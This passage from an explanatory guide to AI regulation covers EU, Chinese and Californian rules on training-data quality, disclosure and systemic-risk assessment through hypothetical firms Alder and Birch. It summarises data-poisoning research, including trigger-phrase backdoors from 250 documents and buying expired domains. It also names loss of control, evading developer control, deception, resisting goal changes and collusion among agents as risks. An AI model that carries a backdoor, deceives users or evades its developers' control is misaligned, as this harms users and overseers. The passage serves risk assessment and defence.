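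In the meantime, companies can use CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification approved for provisional use, and the background report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024). *Standardised bias?*, a critique of the role of standards bodies under the Act, points out that neither is a full standard. The international ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, and its fourth part, on the process for managing it, is already a European standard. ISS's *SRPS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2026* (2026) is the Serbian edition of that part.

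Checklists built from existing guidance tend to cover paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into concrete checks and classes each as a control, such as a document or procedure, or as a test. Eight of its nine checks for privacy and data governance are controls, including logs of every change to the data. The only test is whether the company encrypts its data. The fairness list adds two tests, one for groups missing from the data and one that applies fairness measures across protected groups. Birch could pass nearly all the data-governance checks with thousands of wrong labels in its records, so it also needs to sample the records itself.

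### China's sampling rules

China sets numerical requirements for checking training data. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, and keeps that document's sampling rules. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but regulators draw on it when they assess services open to the public.

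A company must have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data, and at least 96% of them must pass. It must then use software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, to check a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The company must also check each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

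An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which include discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that undermines "core socialist values". A pass rate therefore partly measures political conformity. It does not measure factual accuracy or whether the data suit a purpose such as hiring.

The statistics of the manual check are simple. If 160 of 4,000 items fail, the observed rate is 4%, and the data just pass. The standard error is:

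√(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points

Roughly doubling this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 4.6%. A company that barely passes with a set of one billion documents therefore has about 40 million bad ones, and perhaps as many as 46 million.

A company can also pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 4.5%, a single sample has about a 7% chance of passing. If the company draws ten samples without disclosing it, the chance that at least one passes is roughly even. A reviewer should ask how many samples the company drew and have it commit to the random selection in advance.

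The software check has the opposite weakness. With 100 million documents in the sample, chance hardly matters, but the result depends on what the filter recognises. If it catches only half of the bad documents, a dataset with a true failure rate of 4% appears to have one of 2% and passes.

Even so, the Chinese method has an advantage over Article 10, because an outsider can repeat it and get a comparable result. A European company could use the same random sampling and human inspection, but check for the errors that matter for its own product instead of the listed risks.

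### Tampering

Sampling training data works for finding common faults, but it may miss data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful documents to the data. The attacker may need very few documents, so a sample may not include any of them.

Planting tampered examples in training data can be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could replace the pictures. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets for $60.

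In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to corrupt a language model. Each poisoned document began like a genuine one, continued with a short trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

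The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every setting three times, which made 72 models in total. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it did with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

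Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. These results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, China's manual check of 4,000 random samples would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

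The pretraining tests were limited to gibberish, which is easy to induce and does little harm, and the largest model had about a thirtieth as many parameters as Alder's. The tests did not establish whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code on command. In separate fine-tuning tests, however, the team planted a trigger that made models answer harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This is relevant to Birch because strangers write the CVs it trains on.

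The Code's security measures for systemic-risk models include checking training data for signs of tampering and taking precautions against dishonest staff. Signatories that use other measures must achieve the same protection. The Code does not prescribe a method for checking the data. Alder could compute a digital fingerprint of each file on collection and compare fingerprints before training, which would reveal later changes but not documents poisoned before collection. To guard against those, it could limit how much text comes from any one website and search for unusual phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents.

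A reviewer can test such checks by planting 250 harmless marked documents in a copy of the data and seeing whether the company finds them.

### Removing hazardous material

Removing dangerous knowledge from training data is harder to undo than refusal training, because fine-tuning can strip out a model's refusals more easily than it can restore knowledge the model never acquired. The Code lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, so a provider may choose others. Its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledge that such targeted methods take more effort.

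Filtering is difficult because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 documents in a dataset of a billion is hazardous, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 99,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, many of them probably ordinary biology, and misses 1,000 hazardous ones.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering at a realistic scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to examine those more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology, with no noticeable loss of general ability. They also resisted attempts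 to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. This was more than ten times as much training as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. That advantage was small to begin with, which makes it hard to predict the effect on a more capable model. Performance on ordinary tasks did not meaningfully decline.

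A filter can also remove single words or phrases from a document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with model size. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

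All of these experiments used models far smaller than a systemic-risk model. Those in *Deep Ignorance* used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 1,600 times less than Alder's model. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, and experiments on small models cannot show whether it would.

Filtering also limits only what a model learns from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. If Alder connects its chatbot to a search engine, a user may be able to supply the information that the filter removed. Alder would therefore have to test the model with search switched on and control what the search retrieves.

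## Recording and disclosing what a model was trained on

Once Alder has collected and filtered its training data, it has to describe the data to three audiences. The AI Office can demand detailed technical documentation, companies that build on the model receive a shorter version, and the public gets a summary.

### Three audiences

*Annex XI* and *Annex XII* of the AI Act, both available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, list the contents of the first two documents.

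| | AI Office (Annex XI) | Companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | On request | When they plan to use the model | By release |
| Training data | Type, origin, amount, selection, cleaning, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Type, origin, cleaning | Main sources, broad size ranges |
| The model | Design choices, parameters, compute, energy use, test results | Tasks, parameters, input and output formats, how to integrate it | Name and release date |

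Annex XII does not mention bias checks, which matter to Birch because its hiring tool inherits whatever Alder's model learned. But Article 53 requires Alder to give Birch enough information to understand the model's limits and meet Birch's own duties, so Birch can ask for the bias results. Alder may withhold trade secrets from Birch, but Article 53 does not let it withhold them from the AI Office, which must keep the documentation confidential.

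Signatories of the Code can record both sets of information on one form, which the European Commission (2025) published with the Transparency chapter. They promise to answer customers' requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

Alder can avoid contradictions by drawing all three documents from one register, with a row for each data source. Each row would give the origin, licence, collection dates, number of tokens left after filtering and any opt-out in force at the time.

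### The public summary, field by field

Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a model only retrieves while answering. Alder can therefore leave out whatever its chatbot finds through a search engine.

The first part identifies the provider and the model, and gives the languages, the latest collection date and the amount of each type of data. Providers report the amount of text in one of only three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Alder, with 15 trillion tokens, selects the same range as a company that used ten times as many.

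The second part lists the sources. A provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that type of data. If 9 trillion of Alder's tokens come from public datasets, the threshold is 270 billion tokens, or about two million books of 100,000 words each. Alder could describe smaller datasets in general terms, so it would not have to name a collection like Books3, which contained fewer than 200,000 pirated books.

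For licensed data, the provider only has to confirm that it has licences and state the type of data, since the rightsholders already know about their contracts. The provider names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known or it wants to disclose them.

A provider that crawls the web (collects pages with an automated program) must name its crawlers and describe their purpose, their behaviour, the collection period and the kinds of site visited. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. If Alder crawled two million domains, the most natural reading would require a list of 200,000 names. If the rule instead meant the domains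 that together supplied 10% of the content, the list might have only a few hundred. The 1,000-name limit for smaller companies suggests that the Commission meant a count of domains.

The domain list covers only websites crawled by the provider or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset. A provider that takes its web text from there has to name the archive but not the websites in it.

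The provider must also disclose whether it trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from its other products. If it used synthetic data, it must name the models that generated the data if they are on the market, and describe them if they are not. A last category covers all other data, such as scanned books. The third part of the template covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

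An extract from Alder's summary could look like this:

| Field | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, snapshots from 2024 and 2025, with links; one collection of source code, with a link |
| Licensed data | Yes, text |
| Crawler | AlderBot, January 2025 to October 2026; follows opt-outs and does not bypass paywalls |
| Crawled domains | 200,000 names, in a file for download |
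| User data | None |
| Synthetic data | Text from an unreleased early version of the same model |

A reviewer with access to AlderBot's logs can rank the domains by size and check that those near the top are in the file.

Alder must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data that change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will check whether the provider completed the template properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

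### Copyright as a data duty

EU copyright law lets anyone copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For works published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The copyright policy that Article 53 requires must cover how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs.

The usual method is robots.txt, a text file in which a website owner tells crawlers which parts of the site they may visit. To keep Alder out, a newspaper would write `User-agent: AlderBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`.

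Signatories of the Code's Copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other established opt-out signals. They also promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.

A newspaper needs to know a crawler's name to block it by name. Under Measure 1.3(4), signatories therefore publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, and give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes, such as a web feed. If Alder launches a second crawler, the newspaper can learn of it and add it to the file. Signatories must also provide a contact point for electronic complaints and deal with them within a reasonable time.

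Alder can show that it kept these promises only if it saved the evidence during collection. If the newspaper opts out in March and complains about articles that AlderBot copied in January, Alder needs the January version of the newspaper's robots.txt file. The Code does not clearly require Alder to delete articles it copied before the opt-out. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a stricter practice for the institute's open Apertus models. If a site had opted out of common AI crawlers by January 2025, the institute removed that site from web data going back to 2013.

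Robots.txt protects a website rather than a work, so a newspaper's opt-out does not cover an article that a reader reposts on a forum. The Code's crawling measures also do not apply to archives that others have already collected. Some companies voluntarily go further. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company also applies opt-outs from its own crawler to public web datasets, where those signals are available.

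Before the Code was finished, major copyright holders said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" against crawlers.

### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that the public in the state can use. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so Alder must comply even though its model is too small to fall under SB 53.

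California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include who owns the datasets or where they came from, whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information, and when the developer first used them. Some of these disclosure requirements are more direct than the EU's, but California has no template, no threshold for naming datasets and no required list of domains, so developers can answer in very general terms. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a policy group's page on the law, listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

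xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets.

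In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He accepted that xAI was entitled to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. The law firm Jones Walker points out that he ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in July 2026, with a decision expected later in the year. Lawfare notes that the court's approach to the free-speech claim could affect other AI transparency laws.

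### What the published summaries reveal

The EU duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a sentence or a short paragraph about their training data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

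The five documents were graded against 242 checks. The one for Apertus scored highest, and Microsoft's, for its Phi-4 model, scored lowest. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. By 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The AI Office has sent information requests to more than 30 companies without a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

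The summaries vary widely in detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) can be compared with those for GPT-6 Astra and Apertus 1.5:

| Model | Large public datasets named | Websites crawled | Models used for synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | Types of site only | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; others not named |
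| Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | Types of site only | Not named |
| Grok 4.5 | None | Types of site only | Grok, no version given; others not named |
| Apertus 1.5 | 18, all with links | No details | No details |

None of the three companies published the list of domains. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that mentioned Common Crawl did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot regularly, so without the version a publisher cannot look up which of its pages were in the data.

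These documents are still of some use to publishers, because OpenAI and Anthropic name their crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which websites can then block in future. An author can learn that Anthropic trained partly on "acquired physical texts", but not which ones.

Some answers need careful reading. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on conversations with the model, but in the next field, about its other products, it answered "yes" and named ChatGPT. OpenAI also gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling period, although the company was founded in 2015. The earliest pages must have come from somebody else, perhaps an archive such as Common Crawl.

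The lab's grades are useful for comparing documents, but they mainly measure how well a provider completed the form. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned an A for usefulness in the January assessment partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. Apertus 1.5 has an A+ for usefulness despite missing details on crawling and synthetic data. The grades also don't show whether a summary is true. The AI Office can check that by comparing the summary with the technical documentation and asking for the underlying records.

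### How much detail is enough?

Rightsholders usually want to know whether a company used a particular book, song or article, but even a properly completed EU summary would not tell them. The European Commission argues that the Act requires only a summary and that a list of individual works would go too far. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

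Providers reply that more detail would expose trade secrets. This argument is strongest for the exact mix of data, since a competitor could copy a mix that took months of experiments to find, but the template already lets providers keep the mix secret. The argument is weaker for the list of domains, which Open Future expects to be nearly identical across the major developers because they all train on more or less everything publicly available.

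Fear of lawsuits may better explain the missing lists. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of users' comments, and a published list of domains could help other website owners bring similar claims. That risk is hardly a reason for the law to excuse companies from disclosure, since one purpose of the summary is to help people enforce their rights.

A domain list could also help attackers find expired domains to buy and use to poison Alder's next model. Keeping the list secret gives limited protection because an attacker can safely guess that developers crawl the largest public websites. Alder can reduce the added risk by checking whether a domain has changed hands before crawling it again.

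More detail would not necessarily make the summaries more useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A photographer with one small website gains little from a list of 200,000 domain names if her site falls just below the cut-off.

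A lookup service would help her more. She could enter her domain and learn whether Alder had used content from it, without Alder publishing the whole list. The European Commission recommends but does not require that providers answer such requests about domains missing from their summaries. Requiring it would probably help rightsholders more than lengthening the summary, and it would expose less to competitors and attackers. A lookup would still not identify copies of her photographs on other people's websites.

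## Identifying the systemic risks of a model

Before Alder can test its model for large-scale harm, it has to decide which harms to look for. A company that overlooks a risk at this stage will probably not test for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains the two-part procedure in Commitment 2 of the Code. A provider searches for any risk that meets the AI Act's definition of systemic, and it also assesses four risks that the Code makes compulsory for every signatory.

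### The open search

Under Measure 2.1, Alder starts by listing the risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in the European Commission's text of the Code include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". Alder must also consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models.

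It then compares each candidate with three characteristics that every systemic risk must have:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users the model reaches through other products.

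Six more characteristics are relevant but not essential. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's abilities, grows with the number of users, develops faster than anyone can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate harm. The Code does not weight these characteristics or require a minimum number of them.

Alder also has to look for the sources of each risk. Some are capabilities, such as finding software flaws. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as deceiving users or resisting changes to its goals. The rest are circumstances, including the tools the model can use, the number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A model that writes good attack code poses little danger while five researchers have access to it, but the risk is much greater if Alder connects the same model to the internet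 and offers it to 50 million people.

For AI agents, the Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes collusion with other AI systems. Alder could easily miss such collusion if it only tested one copy of its model at a time.

### A risk that fails the test

Suppose Alder's list includes fraudulent emails. Email fraud causes large losses across the EU and spreads easily, so it plausibly has two of the three essential characteristics. But small, freely available models can also write convincing emails, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Alder can take email fraud off the systemic list, though it should still train the model to refuse to write fraudulent emails.

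The answer could depend on the kind of fraud. An agent that holds thousands of phone calls at once, imitates a relative's voice and adapts its story to each victim may need abilities that only leading models have. Alder should therefore describe a risk precisely before rejecting it.

A reviewer can check the rejection by giving the same task to an older or smaller model. If that model does about as well, Alder was probably right.

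### The four compulsory risks

Whatever the open search finds, Alder must also assess these risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause or much more damaging
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, where the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
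- harmful manipulation, where the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Alder cannot leave one out because it expects the risk to be low. It has to do the analysis and report the low result.

Some of the definitions are broader than their names suggest. CBRN risks include accidents, so Alder should consider a laboratory worker who accidentally causes harm by following a wrong answer, as well as a terrorist. Manipulation can involve a single target, such as a minister deciding whether to close a border.

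### From a risk to a scenario

The risk of "cyber offence" is too broad to estimate, so Measure 2.2 requires scenarios that describe how a risk could lead to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine such scenarios for cyberattacks. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state.

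The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, seemed realistic and would probably benefit from AI. It also removed near-duplicates. Choosing common attacks makes data easier to find but steers attention away from new ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely new kind of attack would need a different approach. Alder should include at least one such scenario, even if it can only describe the attack in words.

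Measure 3.1 requires background information that doesn't depend on Alder's own model. The Code suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and public consultations. It also suggests studying what other models on the market can do, from which Alder can learn how much help attackers can already get elsewhere.

Much of this information is poor for cybercrime, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks. Murray and colleagues found sources estimating that about 30% of ransomware victims pay, and another estimating 56%. The higher estimate may be due to its survey asking companies about their worst attack.

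### A ransomware attack in numbers

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. In one of nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website. They copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without meaningful help from AI. They assumed ten groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success, and a cost to the victim of about $0.8 million per successful attack:

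10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Alder can use this as a baseline and estimate what its model would add. The probabilities for the steps below are invented, but they multiply to the same 6.4%.

| Step | Without Alder's model | With Alder's model |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the website | 40% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 50% | 50% |
| Spread to other computers | 50% | 50% |
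| Copy the data out | 80% | 80% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 80% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 9.6% |

The attack succeeds only if every step does, so Alder multiplies the probabilities:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064

If the model raises the chance of completing the first step from 40% to 60%, the overall chance of success rises by half, to 9.6%. Expected harm also rises by half, to about $154 million a year, so the model adds about $51 million a year.

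Raising any other step's probability of success by half would have the same effect, but some steps are already too likely to succeed for an increase that large. Even if the model made encryption certain to work, total harm would grow by only a quarter. The number of attackers has no such limit. If the model let less skilled criminals attempt the attack and the number of groups rose from 10 to 50, harm would reach $512 million without any step becoming more likely to succeed. Alder would miss this effect if it tested only how much the model helps experts.

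The multiplication is valid only if each percentage assumes that the attackers have completed the previous steps. Suppose half of the target companies have weak security and half have strong security. Attackers can get into 70% of the weak companies and could gain administrator rights at 80% of them. For the strong companies, the figures are 10% and 20%. The averages are 40% and 50%, which multiply to 20%, but the attackers actually complete both steps at 29% of companies:

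(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.29

The simple averages are too low because most of the companies the attackers get into are the weak ones. Alder should therefore ask its experts how likely each step is once the previous one has succeeded, as Murray and colleagues did.

The calculation also assumes that attackers can use the model's full abilities. Alder can add a factor for the chance that its safeguards stop them, but its Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do.

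### How uncertain the figures are

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. For all nine scenarios, the team also had a language model play five invented experts.

For attackers using the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of annual harm from the ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times larger. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline for one part of the attack and gave a figure only a third of it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for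 decisions.

A single "best estimate" can hide this uncertainty. If Alder multiplied the simulated experts' most likely values for the technical steps, it would get a success rate of about 11%. When the team instead drew thousands of combinations from the full range of estimates, the most likely success rate was 1.6%. The estimates for several steps included some very low values, and one low value is enough to pull down the product. A reviewer should ask which method produced a company's figure.

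The same problem can hide the effect of AI. The most likely total for attackers with AI was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline of $102 million. These figures are not directly comparable, because the baseline is a product of single estimates, while the figure with AI is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. When the team compared average harm in both cases, AI increased it in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

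Alder can partly check its baseline against known totals. Murray and colleagues calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as those in the scenario, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with estimated worldwide payments of $813 million in 2024. The rough match makes the baseline more believable but cannot confirm any estimate of what AI adds.

With a range this wide, Alder could not show that the harm would stay below, say, $500 million a year. The model is more useful for finding which assumption affects the result most, so Alder can design tests to narrow it.

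### Words or numbers

Measure 3.4 requires Alder to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. Alder may call the risk "moderate", place it in a grid as unlikely but high-impact, or give ranges such as a 1–5% chance of €100 million to €1 billion in damage.

Words can hide disagreement. Two experts may both write "moderate" when one has $10 million in mind and the other $1 billion. If they gave numbers, they would see the difference and could then trace it to a particular step.

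However, numerical risk estimates need some basis in experience. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ransomware figures, is meant to apply to all four compulsory risks. It started with cyberattacks partly because they are easier to quantify. If an event has never happened, its baseline is zero, and multiplying that by any effect of AI still gives zero. For loss of control, Alder would do better to describe the chain of events and the evidence for each step than to invent a percentage.

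The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimation. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

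Identifying a model's systemic risks is difficult partly because the established methods come from industries such as nuclear power. In the 1970s, engineers began to estimate the chance of a reactor accident by tracing it back to failures of individual parts and combining their probabilities. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do so for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings.

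The AI Office would therefore struggle to fault Alder for choosing one credible method over another. It could more easily object if Alder had no reasons for its choice, because signatories must record why they relied on a particular state-of-the-art method.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a narrower concept, "catastrophic risk", and define it in nearly identical words. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The developer must foreseeably and materially contribute to the harm, and the model must do one of three things:

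- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Both laws exclude risks from information already public in a similar form, so a developer can leave out risks from facts that anyone could find in a textbook.

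Some older summaries of SB 53 give a figure of 100 people, which comes from an earlier version of the bill that the California State Assembly analysed. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds to the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk the requirement that evading control must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, those words are part of the definition of a critical safety incident.

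The differences from the Code are easiest to see in examples.

| Risk | The Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses expert help from the model to kill 60 people with a nerve agent | Compulsory | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent causes $2 billion of damage in one cyberattack | Compulsory | Yes |
| Criminals use the model in thousands of ransomware attacks on small companies | Compulsory | No; people direct the attacks, and each does too little damage |
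| A campaign uses personalised lies to keep voters at home | Compulsory | No |
| Hiring tools built on the model reject people from one ethnic group | Only if the provider finds it systemic | No |

The state laws deliberately leave out manipulation and fundamental rights. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up from many small events, however large the total.

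The state laws reach further than the EU's AI Act on internal use of models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, while the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### The dispute over the compulsory list

While the experts were drafting the Code, civil society groups wanted a longer list of compulsory risks and industry wanted a shorter one. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give other groups of risks equal attention. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In the final Code, discrimination is only one of the examples a provider must consider in the open search, and the compulsory list barely covers fundamental rights except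 under manipulation.

Supporters of a longer list can point to the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, which mentions harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The recital also says that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

The case for a short list rests on the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. In their statement on the final Code, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models. A biased hiring tool might not qualify, since older and smaller models can be biased too. Equality law, data protection law and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems such as Birch's already deal with much of this harm.

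But those rules for high-risk systems apply mainly to Birch, while Alder has the training data and may be the only company able to correct a bias that appears in hundreds of products. Such bias also arguably does depend on advanced capabilities, because employers would not trust a weaker model with the decision. The Code leaves the provider to settle the question first, although the provider has a commercial reason to keep its list of systemic risks short.

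The wording of the definition makes the short list easier to defend. The arrangement is weaker on transparency, because outsiders may never learn which risks a provider considered and rejected. The provider must describe its identification process to the AI Office, but it only has to publish a summary of the Model Report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Publishing the rejected risks, with a sentence explaining each rejection, would take little work and let outside experts challenge the reasons.

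### What company frameworks cover

Leading developers published their own safety frameworks before the Code's rules became enforceable. The 2025 versions agree most on chemical and biological weapons and least on manipulation.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
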